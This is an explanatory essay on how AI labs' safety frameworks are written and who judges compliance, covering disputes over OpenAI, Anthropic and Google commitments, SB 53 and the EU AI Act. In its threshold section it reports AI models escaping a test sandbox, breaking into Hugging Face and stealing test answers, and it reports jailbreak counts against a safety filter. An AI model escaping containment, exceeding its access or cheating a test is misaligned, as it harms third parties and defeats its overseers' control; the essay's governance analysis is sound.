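# Who should decide whether an AI lab kept its safety commitments

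## What AI labs promise and who judges them now

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a document in which a lab sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write their own at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve texts.

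The labs wrote these documents themselves, and their own executives make the final decision on most questions about whether they have followed them. A court or the European Commission can now overrule a lab on some questions.

### What a framework contains

In most frameworks, the lab's central promise is to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. These safeguards might be stronger protection against theft, filters against misuse, or a later release. Nine of the twelve texts contain capability thresholds. Eleven contain measures to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The dangers mentioned most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation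 of AI research.

Labs that worry about the same danger set different thresholds for it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Google DeepMind's comparable level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It reaches Anthropic's if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education make and use biological weapons. None of the labs gives a number for "meaningful", "severe" or "significantly".

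Labs can set numerical thresholds, and xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely heavily on benchmark scores. But a fixed score soon becomes outdated, and Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024, saying they could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for similar reasons. These approaches are more flexible, but they make the outcome depend more on whoever applies the wording.

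### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. One of its thresholds, for automated research and development, covers AI that could do the work of large teams of researchers or greatly speed it up. Anthropic worries that every other danger could then arrive very fast.

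Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. In the second, AI capabilities improve at double the normal pace. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling relative to both the pace it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to accelerate further.

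Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Because progress multiplies, two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double pace has to deliver a scaleup of about 81, rather than the 18 that comes from doubling the yearly figure.

No single test produces that number, so Anthropic estimates it from indicators. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit evaluator (an outside body that tests models or examines a lab's practices), read the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July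 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, just 0.03 below the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed", but neither organization could be sure, even though both had the same data.

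On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy uses the word "expect". That wording also makes the determination depend partly on forecasts, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic has withheld some of those forecasts from the public.

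Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's plan requires the company to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by staff or AI systems. It must also complete ambitious research projects on security and test Claude systematically for harmful tendencies. Its own testers must become better at finding jailbreaks, or ways to defeat a model's safeguards, than all its bug-bounty participants combined. The company will publish the results in Risk Reports and submit them to at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

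Alongside this plan, Anthropic publishes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer at the same threshold should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to delay development and release if it has a clear lead over every competitor at this level and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors at this level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met.

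### Compliance and adequacy

A critic can complain that a lab did not do what it wrote in a text like this, which is a complaint about compliance, or that the lab did so but that this is too little to keep the risk acceptable, which is a complaint about adequacy.

Anthropic's history shows the difference between whether a lab kept its commitments and whether those commitments are strong enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that earlier versions of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with the two-column arrangement. Anthropic argued that if one lab paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Someone may find that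 reasoning wrong and the new text too weak, but a compliance review would not address the objection, because a lab that follows its new text is in compliance.

A dispute about compliance also involves three jobs that different people could do: writing the rule, finding out what happened, and deciding whether that broke the rule. Anthropic (2026) lists a few lapses from its policy's first year on its policy page. In the plainest one, the company had promised to evaluate its models every three months, and its latest evaluations came three days late. Anthropic had set the interval, counted the days, and concluded that it had missed "the full letter" of the requirement at minimal risk to safety. It then extended the interval to six months. The lapse was trivial and the company volunteered it, but Anthropic did all three jobs and resolved the mismatch partly by changing the rule.

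Another entry on the list is harder for an outsider to check than a count of three days. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and Anthropic saw little risk that it had underestimated its models. To check that judgment, an outsider would need expertise and access to the tests.

Fact-finding can also contain a choice that belongs to the rule-maker. When OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted each refusal of a dangerous task as a success, on the view that the model was able but unwilling to do it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls this a defensible decision about which error to prefer, but objects that nobody obliges OpenAI to present it as a decision. The choice errs toward caution. A lab that scored the same refusals as failures would report that the model was less dangerous, and a reader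 who saw only the final score could not tell why.

### The last word inside the labs

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Afterwards they report the decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect directors. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

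The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy where its text has gaps. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. In November Anthropic judged the threshold met without naming a model that crosses it. On a strict reading, the policy therefore does not yet require that review, but Anthropic promises outside review without this condition in its plan for the same threshold. The officer decides which reading applies.

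Staff who suspect a breach can report it to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer also go to a board member. Outsiders have a smaller role. The Trust may call for an outside review and must approve the reviewers, but it had not called for a review of the August report when thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed it that month. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

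OpenAI involves more people. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the test results, judges whether a model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Of the framework's two levels, "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development.

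On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time. In *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made this designation itself while revising its safety framework, a revision that Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Accounts also differ on who does the underlying work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

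Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, corporate councils review and approve the plan for responding to a model that nears a threshold. The framework lists three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Because these are only examples, an outsider cannot know in advance which council would rule on a given model. Except for Anthropic's trustees, everyone with a formal say at the three companies works for the lab or its parent, or sits on the board.

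### Powers outside the labs

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned part of this into a legal duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law requires the lab to follow its framework but largely leaves the lab to decide what an adequate framework is. The lab must describe how it sets its thresholds, but it chooses where they lie. It can also change them if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue a lab for violating its framework. Competitors, employees and members of the public can only ask the attorney general to act.

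The document that contains a promise also matters. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in compliance frameworks separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that applies the relevant parts of its approach to the requirements of California's law and the European code. The attorney general may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a lab's better-known policy, and anyone bringing a claim under SB 53 has to settle whether the law covers the promise before arguing about the facts.

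Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Commission has wider powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as Martino Lena describes. It can demand documents and information from a lab (Article 91). It can require access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints (Article 92). It can also request corrective measures, including restricting a model or withdrawing it from the European market (Article 93). The Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can challenge whether a lab's safety measures are adequate, as well as whether the lab complied.

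In practice, the Commission starts from criteria that the labs wrote. A lab that signs the Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the EU AI Act, is presumed to comply with the Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Martino Lena objects that the Code gives labs too much discretion over what counts as an adequate justification for the criteria they choose. By Lena's account, the Commission can see a lab's reasoning and still lack its own standard for judging it.

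| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act (European Union) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size, but the European ones, set as a percentage, are not. The power to take a model off the market could cost a lab more than any fine.

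### What remains voluntary

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges have no legal force, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one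 just by signing a contract.

Much of the frameworks' content is voluntary in the same sense. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the published list of its planned safety work, as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It calls outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment. A reviewer may publicly disagree with the company's conclusions, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may still go ahead.

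In its policy, Anthropic recommends a different arrangement from the current one, in which third parties would govern all the leading developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether those arguments are adequate. Until governments set that up, Anthropic suggests that independent auditors and standards bodies might do some of this work by agreement with the labs.

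## Stating exactly what is in dispute

The claim "OpenAI broke its safety promises" is too vague to rule on. An adjudicator, the person or body whose ruling should settle the dispute, needs the exact words of the commitment, the document and version in force at the time, the act alleged to have broken it, and some account of what keeping it would have involved. Once the parties have set these out, they may find that they agree on most of them and disagree only about one phrase.

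### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, was accusing the company of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53.

The words at issue are in a table in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires, among other measures, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model is one that works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI said it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that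 OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI answered that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In a note, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and gives the company's "intended meaning". This reading is based on the phrase "in conjunction with", which appears in the neighbouring column of the same table. That column describes the risk that a model with both hacking skill and autonomy could get round the monitoring OpenAI relies on to catch every other danger.

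Both sides can find support in the text. The column of safeguards has its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it can make in a report on misalignment safeguards, which would make little sense if a model without autonomy needed no such report. In OpenAI's favour, the safeguard addresses a risk that the table describes only in combination with autonomy. Another passage calls for a misalignment report when a model is High in any category, which supports OpenAI's critics, but it appears in the row on long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", which supports OpenAI. The stricter reading, that the safeguards are required even for a model without autonomy, fits the words better. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went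 further and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

An adjudicator could ask whether, on 5 February 2026, the framework required misalignment safeguards for a model that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity and using internally on a large scale, regardless of whether the model had long-range autonomy. If it did, the adjudicator could then ask whether OpenAI had those safeguards.

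OpenAI has nearly conceded that it lacked the safeguards. It monitors its staff's use of the model after the fact, and it acknowledges in the system card that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". So on the stricter reading OpenAI probably broke its promise, unless it could show that its internal use was not "large-scale", which the framework does not define. How autonomous the model was matters only on the looser reading.

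Determining whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would be much harder. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on proxy benchmarks and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. The system card contains evidence for each side. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one outside suite of multi-stage attacks, but US government testers found it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

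Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and its members had already judged that this model lacked the autonomy in question. Outside the company, it was up to California's attorney general whether to sue. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. No ruling has become public. OpenAI promised clearer wording in a future version of the framework. That version had not yet come out in August, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

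### Four kinds of dispute

The Codex complaint mixes three disagreements, about what a rule meant, what a model could do, and what the company had in place. An adjudicator needs different evidence for each, and settling what the rule meant first can make it unnecessary to resolve the other two.

| What the parties disagree about | Question to rule on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Did the model have the stated ability on that date? | OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face breach |
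| A safeguard | Did the protection reach the promised level? | Jailbreaks of GPT-5.3-Codex's filters |
| A promised step | Did the lab do or publish what it said it would? | OpenAI's missing risk tiers; Google's Deep Think update |
| The rule itself | Which text, and which reading of it, governs this act? | GPT-5.3-Codex; Anthropic's revised policy |

### Whether a model crossed a threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported that several safety experts thought this met the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework commits OpenAI to "halt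 further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A model can meet the definition of Critical in two ways. It can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favoured Critical but conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws used in this attack may not have been the most severe. But the severity requirement applies only to the part about exploits, so an adjudicator could set it aside and ask whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, whether the strategy was novel, and how much direction the models had received. Security experts could use the logs to answer those questions.

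OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Abdullahi reported that OpenAI's largest frontier reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training by trial and reward) was on hold in August, with no date for resuming. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, but that does not establish what the July models could do.

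The choice of document also affected who could rule. In February the press treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under California law, but in July Nolan described it as a voluntary commitment. Between those dates OpenAI had published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It repeats the Critical definition almost word for word as "Tier 3" for cyber offence, but omits the promise to halt development. A complainant relying on that promise in July would first have had to show that it still had any legal force.

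Labs can also blur whether a model has reached a threshold or is only being treated as if it had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. A lab could argue that a precautionary label creates no duties. OpenAI would have had trouble making that argument, since the same system card describes the label as "activating the associated safeguards".

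A numerical threshold can narrow this kind of dispute but may not end it. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The score clearly exceeded the limit, but xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. A usable threshold therefore has to specify which models it covers as well as the limit itself.

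### Whether a safeguard was good enough

The same GPT-5.3-Codex report shows how a lab decides that a safeguard is good enough. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One safeguard was an automated filter that checked users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous hacking content.

OpenAI hired testers to attack this filter. In 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeated the filter on all six sample requests) and 14 partial ones. A second team spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the filter let through, and confirmed 132 cases. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

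OpenAI concluded that the jailbreaks were "not blocking and will be remediated". It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that it can still detect and ban the people who use them, and that it can fix them quickly. The filter was also only one layer of the defence, and the hired testers had attacked it in combination with earlier models. Whether six universal jailbreaks count as a pass or a failure depends on the standard, so neither the figures alone nor OpenAI's reasons show whether the safeguards were adequate.

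The framework offers a way to identify that standard. For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to identifying a way to measure how well it works and "an efficacy threshold". An adjudicator could ask what threshold OpenAI set for this filter, when it set it, and what the result was. For a simpler classifier that only spots cybersecurity topics, the system card requires it to catch at least 90% of relevant content. The card gives no number of universal jailbreaks that would have delayed the release. If OpenAI set such a number internally, the dispute is over whether it complied. If it never set one, that is a possible breach in itself, and much easier to prove than a claim that the filter was too weak.

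### Whether the lab took or published a promised step

Much can depend on the verb in a promise, even when the dispute is over whether a document exists, which looks like the easiest kind to settle. The Midas Project's second complaint against OpenAI is an example.

On 14 September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The company's Frontier Governance Framework covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. According to the complaint, OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in a tier from one to three for each risk, but published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6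 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

The framework's text is less definite than that. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It omits that qualification when describing how it decides whether to accept a risk, writing that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but never expressly promises to publish the tier. It defines no tiers for manipulation and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

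OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. It had published results under that framework, including Astra's Critical rating. This is a fairly good answer for cyber offence, since Critical and Tier 3 are defined almost identically and a reader can convert one into the other. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, because the framework rates AI self-improvement, which is part of that risk, but has no overall rating that a reader could convert into a loss-of-control tier. In the Astra system card, OpenAI does report that, in tests in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Those results could count as "details" of an assessment, but a reader cannot tell from them whether OpenAI places the model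 in Tier 1, 2 or 3.

The complaint therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether OpenAI reviewed a loss-of-control tier for Astra before release. The company can answer this by producing a dated internal record. If it has none, the unqualified sentence about reviewing tiers is a strong basis for finding a breach. The second is whether OpenAI published enough detail, which depends on whether "details of these assessments" includes the conclusion. Again, only the attorney general could bring a case, and no ruling has become public.

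In Google's case, the dispute was about whether an old test covered a new product. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons longer before answering. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations.

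A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

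The inference is plausible, but the benchmark scores do not prove it. They compare a long-reasoning mode with the standard model, so some of the gap may come from the extra reasoning. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. A test of abstract puzzles also does not measure dangerous abilities, although a jump this large is a good reason to run tests that do. Google's replies amount to two defences, that it had no duty to test again and that it tested again anyway. The quoted commitment is to carry out evaluations, so unpublished tests might satisfy it. An adjudicator should check both defences by asking for evidence of which model users had on 12 February, which version Google had tested, and when. Google's internal councils could have ruled on this before launch, and the attorney general could have examined it afterwards if the promise was part of Google's framework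 under SB 53. Gallagher reports no ruling by either.

### Whether the lab changed or reinterpreted the rule

A lab that finds a rule inconvenient can openly amend it or claim that it always meant something else. Anthropic openly amended its policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* criticised the new policy for favouring "voluntary restraint over hard commitments". In July an expert panel accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

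Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a reason for the change besides competition from other labs. As Gallagher recounts, he said the old text had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting they had those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

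An adjudicator could rule on whether any Anthropic model crossed a threshold in the old policy, while that policy was in force, without the safeguards it required. This is an ordinary compliance question, and the amendment does not erase it. An adjudicator could also rule on whether Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy. Neither ruling would settle the critics' main complaint, which is about the policy's adequacy. No outside body had the authority to stop Anthropic from rewriting a voluntary policy, and the revision took effect.

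In its note about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reinterpreted its safety plan. The company kept the old wording, announced a narrower meaning in the report that accompanied the release, and applied that meaning to that release. Calvin objected that OpenAI could have updated the plan beforehand. Amending it before the release would have drawn criticism, but everyone would have known which rule applied.

Even when a lab amends its commitments openly, it can be unclear which version applied to a particular act. SB 53 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework both allow 30 days to publish a material change. A lab could adopt a new rule on Monday, release a model under it on Tuesday, and publish the rule weeks later. An adjudicator could resolve this by judging each act against the latest version that was public at the time.

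### Why loose drafting pays

A vague promise can earn a lab much the same public credit as a precise one, while restricting it less when a model approaches the promised limit. Commercial pressure can affect how a lab measures its models against a precise rule, as Karnofsky described, but a lab with a vague rule can measure honestly and still interpret the rule in its own favor. It can also wait until a dispute arises before choosing an interpretation, and it holds most of the evidence of what it originally intended.

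The critics in these cases had to prove that a lab had breached commitments qualified by words such as "material", "sufficiently" and "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also reserves the right to use "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Some of this flexibility is justified because fixed tests go out of date. But if a lab's framework gives it enough discretion, the lab can do almost anything and still comply.

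More precise drafting would help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable". In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2026) objects to Meta's use of "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable", and proposes that regulators attach a list of sample tasks to each level of risk. A model that could do any listed task, or another of equal complexity or consequence for safety, would belong to that level. The parties could still argue about "equal", but comparing two concrete tasks is easier than defining "significant" without examples.

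### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

When a contract term has two reasonable meanings, a court may choose the one less favourable to the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. Courts often apply it only when other ways of finding the meaning have failed, and mostly to standard contracts such as insurance policies, which one side drafts and the other can only accept or refuse. The public is in a similar position with a safety framework because it had no say in the wording.

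The rule would probably have decided the GPT-5.3-Codex case. OpenAI wrote that its text could give the impression that High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the safeguards. Under the rule, anyone who accepts that both readings are reasonable would have to adopt the stricter one, and nobody would need to measure the model's autonomy. OpenAI could still contest whether its internal use was large-scale.

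A rule for choosing between two meanings would help less in the other cases. In the September complaint, it might settle that "details of these assessments" includes the tier, but OpenAI would still have the discretion that "where appropriate and practicable" plainly gives it. With Deep Think, the difficulty is how large an increase counts as "material", and the rule does not supply a number. The rule has no bearing on Anthropic's revision, because everyone understands that the new text is weaker.

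A lab facing a fine would also object that courts usually read unclear penal laws in favour of the accused, since people deserve fair warning of what the law forbids. That argument is weaker when the accused chose the words. A lab can remove the uncertainty by publishing a clarification before it acts, as the Midas Project argued OpenAI should have done.

The more serious objection is that labs would respond by promising less, and there is evidence that they would. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's main policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI made a similar division in May. If every unclear sentence counted against its author, lawyers would cut more sentences, including some that would have usefully guided staff even though nobody could enforce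 them.

But the labs weakened their promises without any such rule, so its absence has not kept promises strong. Anthropic attributed its February revision to competition, not to fear of strict interpretation. An openly weaker promise also gives critics and legislators something definite to object to, whereas a vague one can look strong until someone tries to rely on it. The rule is worth adopting for disputes over past conduct, as long as labs can still clarify the wording of their commitments for the future.

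Someone other than the lab has to set a minimum for what a safety framework must contain. Otherwise, a lab could keep clarifying its framework until it no longer commits the lab to anything. California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects this and other early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The state could start by requiring every framework to specify which models each promise covers, what event triggers it, what record will show that the lab kept it, and what the lab will publish.

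## Establishing the facts inside a lab

The records that could settle the complaints about Astra's risk tiers and Google's Deep Think update are on the labs' servers. An adjudicator who cannot see them has to take the lab's word, so someone with access must first examine the records and report what they contain.

Asking labs to publish more would help only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that labs have good reason to keep many safety details confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also don't check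 the procedures around a model, including whether the lab's monitoring covers every internal use.

### Should the investigator also rule?

An evaluator that spends months in a lab's offices needs the staff's goodwill, bargains with management over what it may publish, and forms its own theory of what went wrong. If it also rules on whether the lab kept its commitments, nobody else can hear objections from the lab that the evaluator misread the logs, or from the complainant that the evaluator grew too friendly with the lab. Staff may also talk less freely to an evaluator that can penalise their employer.

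Having one body both investigate a lab and judge whether it kept its commitments is faster and exposes secrets to fewer people. It also requires fewer experts, and few people can read a training log. The European Commission does both under the AI Act, but labs can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, which makes the combination easier to accept.

For simple questions, it hardly matters whether the investigator also makes the decision. Anthropic's evaluations were three days late, for example, and establishing that did not require a separate investigator. But when experts can read the same evidence in two ways, as METR and Anthropic did with the figures on research acceleration, separating the two roles is worth the delay. The evaluator reports what it found and how sure it is, both sides respond, and someone who did not gather the evidence decides.

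### Six choices in a compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a manual for the fact-finder. In such a review, an independent party checks whether a lab complied with its safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. The paper poses six questions about how to design a review and suggests three sets of answers.

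| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the subject |
| What information can they consider? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework's text as it stands | With a light checklist of controls | With a comprehensive checklist of controls |
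| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders get a private summary | A summary report; key stakeholders get the details privately |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to any action | Delay to certain actions until the lab complies in a few key areas | Delay to certain actions until the lab complies in key areas |
| When? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

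Reviewers can use four kinds of information to establish the facts inside a lab. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows how the company means to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, describes how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational information shows what staff actually do, and reviewers get it through interviews and outside inquiries. Technical information comes from the models, code and monitoring systems.

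The minimalist review is almost useless to an adjudicator. An accountant working from an organisation chart could not have found out whether OpenAI had misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the public would have learned only that a review had taken place. Settling disputes over thresholds and safeguards requires technical sources, which only the comprehensive version includes.

Even in that version, a yearly review can come many months after a disputed release. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by events, though none of their three packages uses them. Brundage and colleagues would check slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, hold reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor whatever changes fastest. The reviews after a release or an incident matter most for settling disputes.

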